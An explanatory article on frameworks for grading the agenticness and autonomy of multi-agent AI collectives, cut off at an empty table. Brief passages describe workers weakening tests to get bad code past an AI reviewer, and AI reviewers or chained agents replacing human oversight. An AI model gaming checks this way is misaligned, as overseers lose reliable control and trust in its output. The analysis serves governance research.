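# Grading the agenticness of multi-agent AI collectives

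## Agenticness frameworks and multi-agent systems

Agenticness is the degree to which an AI system has the features associated with agents, such as pursuing a goal, acting on its surroundings and working without constant direction. The term implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. Researchers and policy writers need the term because many AI products now take actions as well as answer questions, to widely varying degrees.

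Most of these products are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layers in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus a memory, a set of tools (functions the model can call, for instance to search the web or run code) and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model so it can choose the next. An agent with a software bug to fix might read the code, edit a file, run the tests, see an error message and edit the file again. The deployed system consists of agents and human operators working together within an organisation.

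A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact. Usage is loose: as *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) notes, people often apply the label to several calls to one language model that a program strings together, as well as to genuinely distinct AI systems. Some invented examples give an idea of the range:

- In a coding team, a lead agent divides a programming task among four workers, a reviewer checks their code and a deployment agent puts it into service. One human states the goal and receives the result.
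- In a panel, nine copies of one model answer the same question separately, and the majority decides.
- In a market, many agents with different owners trade with one another and share no task.

A collective is a set of interacting AI agents (its members) graded as a single unit, whether or not the set is itself an agent. The main frameworks for grading agenticness grade a single AI system, so they leave users to decide whether to grade an individual member or the collective.

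### Why governance writers grade by degrees

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' current definitions. OpenAI's focuses on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on language models that direct their own process and use of tools. In January 2026, Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI, apparently the only formal one of its kind, according to Raji and Bashir (2026) in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*. The framework's drafters concede that there is no consensus on the term.

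One response is to give up on a yes-or-no definition. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, saw no clear line between "agents" and the systems of their day, such as GPT-4. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, came to much the same view after looking at how differently many disciplines define agency. They instead list characteristics and ascribe more agency to a system the more of these it has, particularly in combination. They chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their algorithms do, and they insist that using it moves no responsibility from humans to machines.

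Regulation is another reason to grade agenticness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that rules without gradations would hold very different agents to the same standard, needlessly burdening some and leaving dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent that automates a single task, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a means of override. As a precedent, they cite the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which range from a car that a human drives entirely to one that needs no driver under any conditions.

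In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) accepts that agenticness comes in degrees but first sets minimum conditions for counting as an agent. A system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some record of the state of its environment between interactions. A simple chatbot fails this test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, treat ChatGPT-3.5 as an "agent or proto-agent" and give it a full set of grades. Much of this dispute is verbal, since a low grade can serve nearly the same purpose as exclusion. The difference would matter in a law that attached duties to anything that counts as an agent.

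### The dimensions proposed in 2023

A dimension is one feature that comes in degrees and receives its own grade. Chan and colleagues name four:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it when they have not spelled out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human who mediates or intervenes.
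- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system behaves as though someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long horizon, or both.

They illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It finds and selects the papers itself, and the user no longer specifies which ones are relevant and, as they point out, no longer can. Moving from the search engine to this system increases both underspecification and directness of impact, as is typical. The list is based on principal-agent theory from economics, in which a principal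 delegates a task to an agent who has different information and incentives. Below, "principal" means the person or system that gives an agent its goal and may direct or stop it.

Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as a system's capacity to "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", with four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law has more of it than a classifier that only sorts the same questions by subject. Environmental complexity covers whether the settings in which the system succeeds span several domains, involve many stakeholders, require long time horizons or call for several external tools. Expert play at any board game therefore ranks above expert play at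 chess alone. Adaptability is the ability to react to novel or unexpected circumstances, which a human customer-service representative does better than an automated one that follows fixed rules. Independent execution is the extent to which the system reliably achieves its goals with little human intervention or supervision, as when a car drives itself under certain conditions.

Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and moral patienthood (the status of a being whose interests count morally). They also distinguish it from the generality of a system's capabilities, but this distinction is hard to maintain because their concept of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and the programming-and-law example is partly about breadth.

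With either framework, an assessor can judge that one system has more of a feature than another, as with the two board-game players, but neither framework has fixed levels that two assessors could each assign and compare.

### A framework with levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agenticness on four properties, which they drew from seven definitions of agents in computer science. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, which usually comes from one or more humans, though they allow that it could come from another AI system. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity is how intricate a goal the system can form or pursue. They compare such a goal to a maze and consider the number of steps, the choices at each junction, the actions that must run in parallel, and any competing criteria and constraints. Generality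 is the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and cognitive tasks.

The framework appeared in *Nature* on 12 August 2026 under the title *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, lists the same four dimensions and refers again to gradations for each. The levels given here come from the 2025 preprint. Three of the dimensions have a simple scale from 0 to 5.

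| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Conducts a single automated task; the principal directly oversees all others | Pursues one unified goal fairly directly | Masters one specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Conducts a range of automated tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control | Pursues one unified goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
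| 3 | Performs most tasks independently; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across task domains that draw on different cognitive capabilities |
| 4 | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, possibly hard ones, and must balance and sequence them | Works across most human cognitive task domains |
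| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight or control | Does all of the above, generates its own goal structures without bound and interprets underspecified objectives | Fulfils the entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

An agent's efficacy level, from E.0 to E.5, depends on how much the agent can change and in what kind of environment. Constrained impact (the preprint also calls it minor) is typically local, temporary and limited in scope. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting. Comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment. A simulated environment has firm boundaries and often allows a reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through humans who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, it affects tangible objects directly.

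| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

None of the three environments fits an agent that changes a live database or moves money between accounts. Such an agent has real effects, often with no reset and no human in between, but it touches no tangible object. Much of what language-model agents do is of this kind, including the work of the deployment agent in the coding team. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face this problem when they classify Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They place it mainly in the mediated environment but grant that it can affect the world more directly by calling other software. They describe the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might be worth adding.

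A system's levels on all four dimensions form its profile. The preprint has four examples:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, as a stand-alone chat system | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo, a self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

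These historical profiles are useful for seeing how the grading works, but newer models have long since replaced both language models, and the profiles don't indicate how current agents would score. Waymo earns A.4 because the car drives without human control while people monitor it remotely and can help in unusual cases. Its generality is G.2 because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity because it can coordinate several objectives over longer sequences of action.

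Some of the grades are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo E.1 because the rules of Go confine it and it can affect only the outcome of games. That is reasonable, but they also write in the preprint that AlphaGo has complete mastery of its small domain, and comprehensive control of a simulated environment is E.3 in the matrix, so a second assessor could have read the matrix differently. They give ChatGPT-3.5 GC.3, the level for breaking a complex goal into subgoals, although they write that it lacks the reasoning to do this once goals become complex enough.

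A profile also describes a deployment more than a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that tools, memory or a new setting can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same, so they recommend reappraising it regularly.

### Which dimensions correspond

The three frameworks overlap considerably, but shared names don't reliably show where. Bent matches independent execution with directness of impact, and goal complexity with long-term planning. The other matches in the table below come from comparing the definitions.

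| Feature | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without human intervention | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy; partly efficacy |
| Finding the means to a stated goal | Underspecification | No separate dimension | Autonomy; goal complexity |
| Difficulty of the goal | No separate dimension | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
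| Long time horizons | Long-term planning | Environmental complexity | Goal complexity |
| Behaving as if towards an objective | Goal-directedness | Assumed | Assumed above GC.0 |
| Reacting to the unexpected | No separate dimension | Adaptability | Discussed under goal complexity |
| Size and seriousness of effects | No separate dimension | No separate dimension | Efficacy |
| Breadth of tasks | No separate dimension | Goal and environmental complexity | Generality |

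The first row is the closest match, but even there the frameworks can classify the same system differently. Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to their directness of impact. They give the example of factory robots, many of which are highly autonomous but, in their view, have no agency, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would rate such a robot high on autonomy and low on generality and goal complexity. Both descriptions rest on the same facts, but they differ on whether a lack of human control makes a system somewhat agentic by itself or only when combined with other features.

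Directness of impact also overlaps with efficacy, because the distinction between mediated and physical environments depends on whether a human stands between the agent and the effect. But efficacy also includes the size of the impact, which directness leaves out. For example, an agent that switches one lamp on and off unaided has a very direct but very small impact.

Each framework classifies long horizons differently, as a separate dimension, a property of the environment, or one aspect of goal complexity. Later work has merged these categories. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts the four dimensions of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and cites Chan and colleagues to support treating long horizons as part of goal complexity. Merging the categories is convenient, but it obscures the difference between how long a task takes and how complex its goal is. Keeping a building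 at a steady temperature for ten years is a long task with a simple goal, while a difficult scheduling problem may take only a minute to solve.

Shavit and colleagues' "environmental complexity" measures how hard it is to succeed in an environment, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "efficacy" measures how much depends on what happens there. Go is very hard, but little depends on the outcome of a game, so AlphaGo is rated E.1 for efficacy even though it is a formidable player.

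The other two frameworks do not grade goal-directedness. Shavit and colleagues assume that one can model an agentic system as having goals, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity without a goal is not an agent. Assuming a goal is fairly safe for a single system with a stated task, but much less safe for something like the market, whose members each have a goal while the whole has no obvious one.

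In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) instead propose preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation and goal persistence. They hope to measure all three from a model's internal activity. Bent adds learning and temporal coherence (consistent operation over time through memory and awareness of state). Bent also grades the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town of language-model agents, but counts coordination with other inhabitants towards each agent's own environmental interaction and gives no profile for the town as a whole.

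### Why levels are ranks

The numerals in A.3 or GC.4 are ranks, so the definitions do not support arithmetic on them, and an average of levels has no fixed meaning. A.4 is more autonomous than A.3, but the scale does not specify by how much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the driving scale from which they adapted theirs as categorical. Relabelling the six autonomy levels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would preserve every judgement about which of two systems is more autonomous but change the judgements about the size of the difference.

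The wording of the levels also suggests that the steps between them are unequal. Moving from A.1 to A.2 takes a system from one automated task to a range of them, while moving from A.4 to A.5 removes the principal's control altogether. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are well aligned and significantly limited.

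The efficacy scale is less reliable than the others because it merges two orderings, impact and environment, into one. Except for agents that only observe, a step up in either adds one level. E.3 therefore covers comprehensive control of a simulation, intermediate impact through human intermediaries, and constrained impact on physical objects. Nobody has shown that these are equivalent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the weights may need adjusting for particular uses. An assessor who gave the physical world more weight would rank constrained physical impact above comprehensive control of a simulation, which would change the order of systems as well as the distances between them.

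Parts of the framework may be measurable as real quantities. For goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring the length of the tasks a system completes against the human effort that comparable tasks require. For efficacy, they mention empowerment, a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive, which they scale from 0 to 1. Either measure would show how far apart systems are, as well as how they rank. But each captures less than the full dimension, because task length misses the trade-offs within a goal, and influence over future perceptions differs from influence over what matters to people.

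Ranks on different dimensions have no common unit either. A.4 is not equivalent to GC.4, so adding the ranks in a profile is no better justified than averaging them. The scales do allow profiles to be compared dimension by dimension. One profile is higher than another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Among the four published profiles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is higher than ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo is higher than AlphaGo. The other three pairs cannot be ordered. For instance, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality, and the framework does not specify how to weigh these dimensions against each other.

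## What it means for a collective to have a profile and to exceed its members

The claim that a collective has high autonomy could mean that every member has it, that the typical member has it, or that the collective has it as a unit. Since autonomy levels are ranks, "typical" has to refer to the median member rather than an arithmetic average. The coding team, the panel and the market, with a few details added, show how these readings come apart:

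- In the market, 70 of 100 agents buy and sell without asking anyone, and the other 30 need their owners' approval for each purchase. The typical member has high autonomy, but not every member does.
- In the panel, each copy works out its answer without supervision and its vote counts automatically, but nobody acts on the majority's answer until a human confirms it. Every member has high autonomy in its own task. The panel as a unit has less, because it needs a human for the decision that matters.
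- In the coding team, the lead agent monitors each worker and can stop it, but can't release any code without the reviewer's approval. The reviewer and the deployment agent each do one fixed job when the lead agent calls on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow a principal to be another AI system, so every member works under some direction or control. The team as a unit works without any between the human's request and the finished product.

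The market as a whole has no clear autonomy level. Nobody directs it, which suggests A.5, but the scale measures independence in performing tasks, and the market has no assigned task.

The level of a collective's most prominent member may be a poor guide to the level of the collective. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a collective of AI agents that passed assignments to one another on a message board, and describes one of them as a major coordinator but not the author of the collective project. Observers looking for someone to blame may pick out such a leader even when the collective's behaviour mostly came from elsewhere.

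### Grading a collective that may not be an agent

A collective can have a profile without being an agent. An assessor can ask how often humans intervene in what a set of AI agents does, and how large the set's effects are, without deciding whether the set is itself an agent. Dimensions that mention goals need more care, but the scale includes a level, GC.0, for something that pursues no goal. The market could be at GC.0 and still have high efficacy, since its trades could ruin people.

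Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any group is an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the idea in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sets out the conditions for agency that List built on this work. An agent needs:

- representational states, which encode how things are
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be
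- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states.

List holds that firms, courts and states really are agents when suitably organised, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. The conditions for agency don't require a brain, and List thinks biological, social and electronic "hardware" can all meet them. In a 2021 article he applied this view to AI systems and asked who is responsible for what they do. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, he concluded that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers make it moral or an agreement transfers liability for its actions. The reply argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous.

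*From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the theory of group agency to collectives of AI agents. Its example is a fully automated corporation, which might have representational and motivational states distinct from those of its members. Such a group could be designed or could emerge from a market in AI services.

Of the three running examples, the coding team most plausibly meets List's conditions. Its task list and test results represent the state of the software, the human's request supplies an aim, and the deployment agent acts. The panel forms a joint answer but does little with it. Prices in the market arguably carry information about supply and demand, but it's hard to find anything that encodes a goal of the market as a whole.

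The opposing view is that only individuals act. Fourie traces one version to H. D. Lewis, who argued after the Second World War that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Manuel Velasquez similarly argued that a corporation's actions originate in its members, and that the corporation carries out their intentions while also shaping them. In his view, people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas groups have them only in an "as if" sense.

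Velasquez's argument is harder to apply to AI collectives, because it is at least doubtful that their members have conscious minds. If a language-model agent, like a group, has only as-if intentions, his contrast between the individual and the group disappears. Lewis's view doesn't depend on that contrast in the same way, but an assessor could accept his view and still grade collectives. "The team released faulty code" may be shorthand for what seven agents did and still be true and useful. The shorthand view also doesn't imply that a collective's levels follow from its members' levels. The individual acts include directing, informing and checking other agents, and a list of the members' levels leaves out who does this to whom.

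*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) avoids the metaphysics. It counts a group as a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. *The Hermon Moment* notes that coordination alone is a much weaker requirement than most philosophers set.

### Whether several agents make a system agentic

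Some official European definitions tie agenticness to the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes AI agents as single systems and writes that agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". Darous (2026) quotes this in *Agentic AI*, when comparing definitions for the French data protection authority. A report on Europe's agentic AI sector equates agentic AI with a multi-agent system in which each agent performs one subtask.

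In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) call this a category error. In their view, the loop and the tools make a system agentic, however many models it contains. A single model in such a loop is highly agentic if it has permission to change a live database and run code, while many models that pass messages to one another without tools or a loop may have very little effect on the world. The potential for harm depends on the loop and the permissions, so a rule based on the number of models regulates the wrong feature.

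In the running examples, the panel has nine members, but if none of them has tools, it can only give a human an answer. The deployment agent from the coding team could do far more damage by itself. Having many agents is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high level on any dimension. Adding an agent may still change a level because of what that agent does. For example, a second agent that approves the first one's work in place of a human may raise the pair's autonomy.

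Osmond and Jego also reject levels of autonomy. They regard the move from a single response to a continuous loop as a change of structure that a sliding scale can't capture. But they call one system "highly agentic" and another limited, so they still need some measure of degree. The loop works better as a threshold that separates agents from other software, since systems that have one still differ in how much they can do unsupervised.

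European bodies also agree less than this criticism suggests. Osmond and Jego attribute the sector report to the European Commission, but the Commission's notice announcing it, *Agentic AI* (2026), names the StepUp StartUps consortium as its publisher. The Commission's own guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, observes only that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, and that the relation between this term and "AI agents" is still evolving. Spain's data protection authority, which Darous also quotes, allows for "one or more agents".

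### Where the collective ends

Before grading a collective, an assessor has to decide what belongs to it. The assessor can start with *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which treats agents as one system if they can affect each other's actions or knowledge, and defines a link as any channel through which this happens. The coding team and the market both qualify. The panel is a borderline case because its members answer separately and only the vote count connects them.

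Most deployed agents have links to something outside, so links alone can't determine a collective's boundary. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) recommends drawing it by controllability and coupling, which roughly means what an agent can control and how closely the parts depend on one another. Processes that are useful independently are better candidates for separate agents. Ownership is another criterion. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, separates agents that one provider coordinates from agents that interact across organisations, where nobody can see the whole system. The coding team has a natural boundary because one provider coordinates it, but the market spans organisations, so any line around it will be partly arbitrary.

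The choice can change the grades. The table shows illustrative levels for the coding team as an assessor moves one component at a time.

| Component | If it is inside | If it is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The team approves its own code: A.4 | The team needs outside input for critical decisions: A.3 |
| Deployment agent | The team changes a live service | The team only writes and tests code, so its efficacy is lower |
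| Shared memory | The team can follow a plan for days, which supports higher goal complexity | Each session starts afresh, so long sequences of subgoals are out of reach |
| Human who states the goal | Nobody outside directs the unit: A.5, whatever the AI agents do | The human sets the task and can step in if something goes wrong: A.4 |

The last row shows why the human should be left out of the unit when grading autonomy. The autonomy scale measures independence from a principal, so a unit that contains its own principal automatically scores high. Richard and colleagues do count human operators as part of the deployed system, which makes sense for testing whether an organisation gets good results.

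A developer who wanted a lower autonomy grade could place the AI reviewer outside the collective's boundary and describe its approval as external oversight. The wording of the scale allows this, since a principal may be an AI system, but it would hide the fact that no human checks the code. If the grade is meant to help decide how much human oversight a system needs, AI reviewers belong inside the boundary, and the assessor should state the boundary next to the profile.

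Counting the members can be as hard as drawing the boundary. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Copies complicate the count because they may share only a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or also its instructions, or the entire conversation so far. If the panel's nine copies share all of these, one could describe the panel as a single agent that answers nine times, with no separate members to compare it with.

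Collectives also change over time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open when one agent becomes a different agent, and so when an assessor should draw up a new profile. This question can arise in more ways for a collective than for a single system, because an operator can replace a worker, add a second reviewer or give the lead agent the right to deploy code without altering any model. *How to Count AIs* compares this kind of gradual replacement to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. An assessor doesn't need to decide whether a coding team that loses its reviewer is still the same team, because either way the old grade no longer describes how the team works.

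### What counts as exceeding

A collective exceeds its members on a dimension when its level is higher than that of every member. If the members' levels are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the collective's level is *c*, the condition is

*c* > max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

The condition uses only the order of the levels, so it works for ranks. It also requires direct scoring, which means applying the dimension's definition to the collective itself. An assessor who instead gave the collective its highest member's level could never find that the collective exceeds its members.

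Each member is graded on the role and permissions it has in the collective. A powerful model that only sorts incoming messages therefore gets a low grade, even if it could do the whole job alone with the right tools. A collective that exceeds its members does more than any of them does in its assigned role, but one of them might be able to do as much in a different deployment.

A collective may exceed its members on one dimension and fall below all of them on another. It can also have a higher profile than each member without exceeding the best member on any dimension. Suppose one agent has A.4 and GC.2, another has A.2 and GC.4, and the pair together reaches A.4 and GC.4. The pair's profile is higher than either agent's, but on each dimension it only matches the better agent. One would expect this from specialists who compensate for each other's weaknesses.

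The scales also limit what an assessor can detect. A collective can't exceed a member that is already at level 5, and an improvement too small to reach the next level doesn't register.

Beating the average member is a weaker achievement than exceeding the members. The difference is easiest to see with a real quantity such as task length. For example, three agents might be able to complete programming tasks that would take a skilled human one, one and four hours, an average of two hours. If the three work as a team and complete three-hour tasks, the team beats the average but does worse than its best member. If the team completes six-hour tasks, it outperforms every member, but whether it also reaches a higher level depends on where the boundaries between levels are.

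Three agents usually use more computation than one, and some of a team's advantage may come from that alone. An experiment can test this by giving the best single agent the same total computing budget as the team. If a team completes six-hour tasks and its best agent could complete eight-hour tasks with the whole budget, the owner would have done better not to build a team. If the agent could complete only five-hour tasks, the extra computation would not fully explain the team's result. This comparison matters to someone deciding what to build, but it does not affect the grade of a team already in use, because the team completes six-hour tasks even if it wastes computation.

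## Autonomy when agents supervise one another

Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. For a member of a collective, "external" can mean outside the agent or outside the collective, and another member's orders are external only in the first sense. A worker in the coding team that does only what the lead agent tells it has very little autonomy relative to the lead agent, but it acts freely relative to the human who asked for the software, since that human never looks at its work.

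Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels have the same ambiguity, because every level below A.5 refers to the principal. Since the principal may be another AI system or control mechanism, a grade of A.1 doesn't imply that a human is watching. This matters for any rule attached to the levels. For example, a rule that requires only periodic review at A.1 would apply to six of the coding team's seven members, although no human directly constrains those six.

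A member's autonomy grade is therefore incomplete unless it names the principal. For the collective, the principal has to be someone outside it.

### The internal-supervision argument

A collective can be highly autonomous even if its members have little autonomy. The argument has three premises:

1. A system's autonomy is the absence of direction or control from outside that system.
2. When one member of a collective supervises another, the control comes from outside the supervised member but from inside the collective.
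3. Supervision of this kind therefore lowers the member's autonomy without lowering the collective's.

A collective can therefore be highly autonomous even if its members are closely supervised, as long as outsiders have little control over it. Similarly, every employee of a firm may answer to a manager while the firm runs its daily business without outside direction.

Internal supervision raises a collective's autonomy only when an AI reviewer takes over from a human, so the argument doesn't show that internal supervision makes a collective autonomous. If an operator adds an AI reviewer to a team whose code nobody checked before, the team is as independent of humans as it was. The same is true if a human still checks everything after the AI reviewer.

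*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) recommends a version of this replacement as a design technique. An orchestrating agent gives a sub-task to a specialised agent instead of a human and uses the result without human involvement, which raises the effective autonomy of the whole system. The paper focuses on sub-tasks more than approvals, but approving another agent's work is also a task that a human can hand over. It restricts the technique to well-defined sub-tasks for which the applicable rules don't require human sign-off, and warns that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than a human's.

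One of Safin and Balta's examples is a public body that sorts incoming documents and emails each to the responsible unit. One agent summarises the document and another writes a justification for the proposed classification. In one version, an expert had to approve every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped this requirement, and the system now consults an expert only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Safin and Balta give the system their highest autonomy level for cases above the threshold and their second-highest for the rest.

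### Scores for the running examples

Applied to the three running examples, the scale of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gives the illustrative levels below.

| Collective | Members | Whole | Principal of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding team | Lead agent A.3; the other six A.1 | A.4 | The human who states the goal |
| Panel | A.4 each | A.3 | The human who confirms the answer |
| Market | 70 at A.4, 30 at A.3 | No level | None |

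If the reviewer counts as a control mechanism over the lead agent, that agent gets A.3 because it needs the reviewer's approval for releases. The other six members get A.1 because each does one job at the lead agent's direction. The team gets A.4, higher than any of its members, because the human steps in only if something goes wrong. If a human had to approve each release, the team would drop to A.3, the same level as the lead agent.

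The order is reversed in the panel, because only the whole needs a human's confirmation. The members' grade is open to dispute, because the scale combines the range of tasks a system performs with its freedom from oversight. Answering a question is arguably a single automated task, which would suggest A.1, but the members answer without a human's confirmation, which would suggest a higher grade.

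The market has no task and no principal. It would be easier to grade if an exchange operator could suspend trading, because graders could then assess how much control the operator has from outside the market.

### Whether internal checks constrain less

A check constrains behaviour whether a human or an AI performs it. If the AI reviewer rejects the same code a human would, the coding team releases the same software as a team with a human reviewer. Yet the AI-reviewed team gets A.4 and the human-reviewed team A.3, which looks arbitrary to anyone who wants the grade to indicate how dangerous a system is.

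One reply is that the grade depends on where control comes from, not how much there is. A single agent that rereads its code before releasing it is not under external control. Having a second model reread the code may catch more mistakes, but the control still comes from inside the system.

The other reply is that the objection assumes an agreement that an assessor would have to establish. An AI reviewer pushes the workers towards code that it accepts. If it approves anything that passes the tests, a worker can get bad code through by weakening the tests. The reviewer may also be prone to the same errors as the workers, particularly if they run on the same model, and is then likely to miss those errors in the workers' code.

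The objection still has some force in practice, because a team can have both a high autonomy grade and good internal checks. A team at A.4 with a strict reviewer will release much less faulty code than one at the same grade with no reviewer. A human who approves everything keeps a team's grade at A.3 but constrains it less than a strict AI reviewer would. An assessor who cares about harm needs to know how well each check works as well as who performs it.

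A human could also write the rules that the AI reviewer applies. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a separate five-level scale for the autonomy that an organisation is willing to allow. Its upper levels move control from supervision while the system runs to rules set in advance, and finally to delegated authority, where humans only set policies. Control through advance rules therefore ranks high on this scale. That seems right, since a person who wrote the rules last month can't respond to a case that the rules don't cover.

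### The user's role when another agent approves

Another way to grade autonomy is by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its work at any time |
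| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves problems the agent cannot, such as a missing password |
| L5 | Observer | Reads activity logs; has no control except an emergency off-switch |

Other work has adopted the scheme, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk. The level names can mislead because an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent list beside the scheme, uses "consultant" and "collaborator" to describe the AI instead of the user. At the top level, L5, Safin and Balta's adaptation lets the human monitor the agent and intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues leave the human only an off-switch.

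Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every step. They define the user as the human or AI that makes the initial request for an agent's services. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks the chatbot for clarification, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it didn't start the exchange.

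Under this definition, the role of an agent that approves another's work depends on who requested the work. If the lead agent assigns a task to a worker and then signs off the result, it is the worker's user and can have the approver role. The reviewer has requested nothing from the worker, so it is not the worker's user and none of the five roles fits it. The lead agent is also the reviewer's user because it requests the review, even though the reviewer can block the lead agent's release.

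For the team as a whole, the user is the human, so the reviewer's approval doesn't count as user involvement and can't lower the team's autonomy level. This supports the internal-supervision argument, though Feng and colleagues don't make it.

They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. They expect these certificates to help developers combine agents. A system entirely of L1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for an operator. A system entirely of L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit. They consider a mixture of levels, or many L2 agents working together, more promising.

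An L2 agent's collaborator may be another AI agent. Twenty agents certified at L2 could collaborate with one another and leave the human only observing, so that the system as a whole operates at L5. To prevent this, the certifying body would have to examine the assembled system.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for single agents could be adapted to collectives. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues allow an AI agent to stand in for the user. To test a collective, the evaluator would need to run the whole team with a user from outside it, because help from another member would not count as user involvement.

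### Autonomy measured against a human supervisor

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) study groups of humans and AI agents, and ask how autonomous the agents can become before it is impossible to assign responsibility for what the group does. Each AI agent has an autonomy profile made up of four quantities between 0 and 1, rather than ranks.

| Part | What it captures | Measure |
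|---|---|---|
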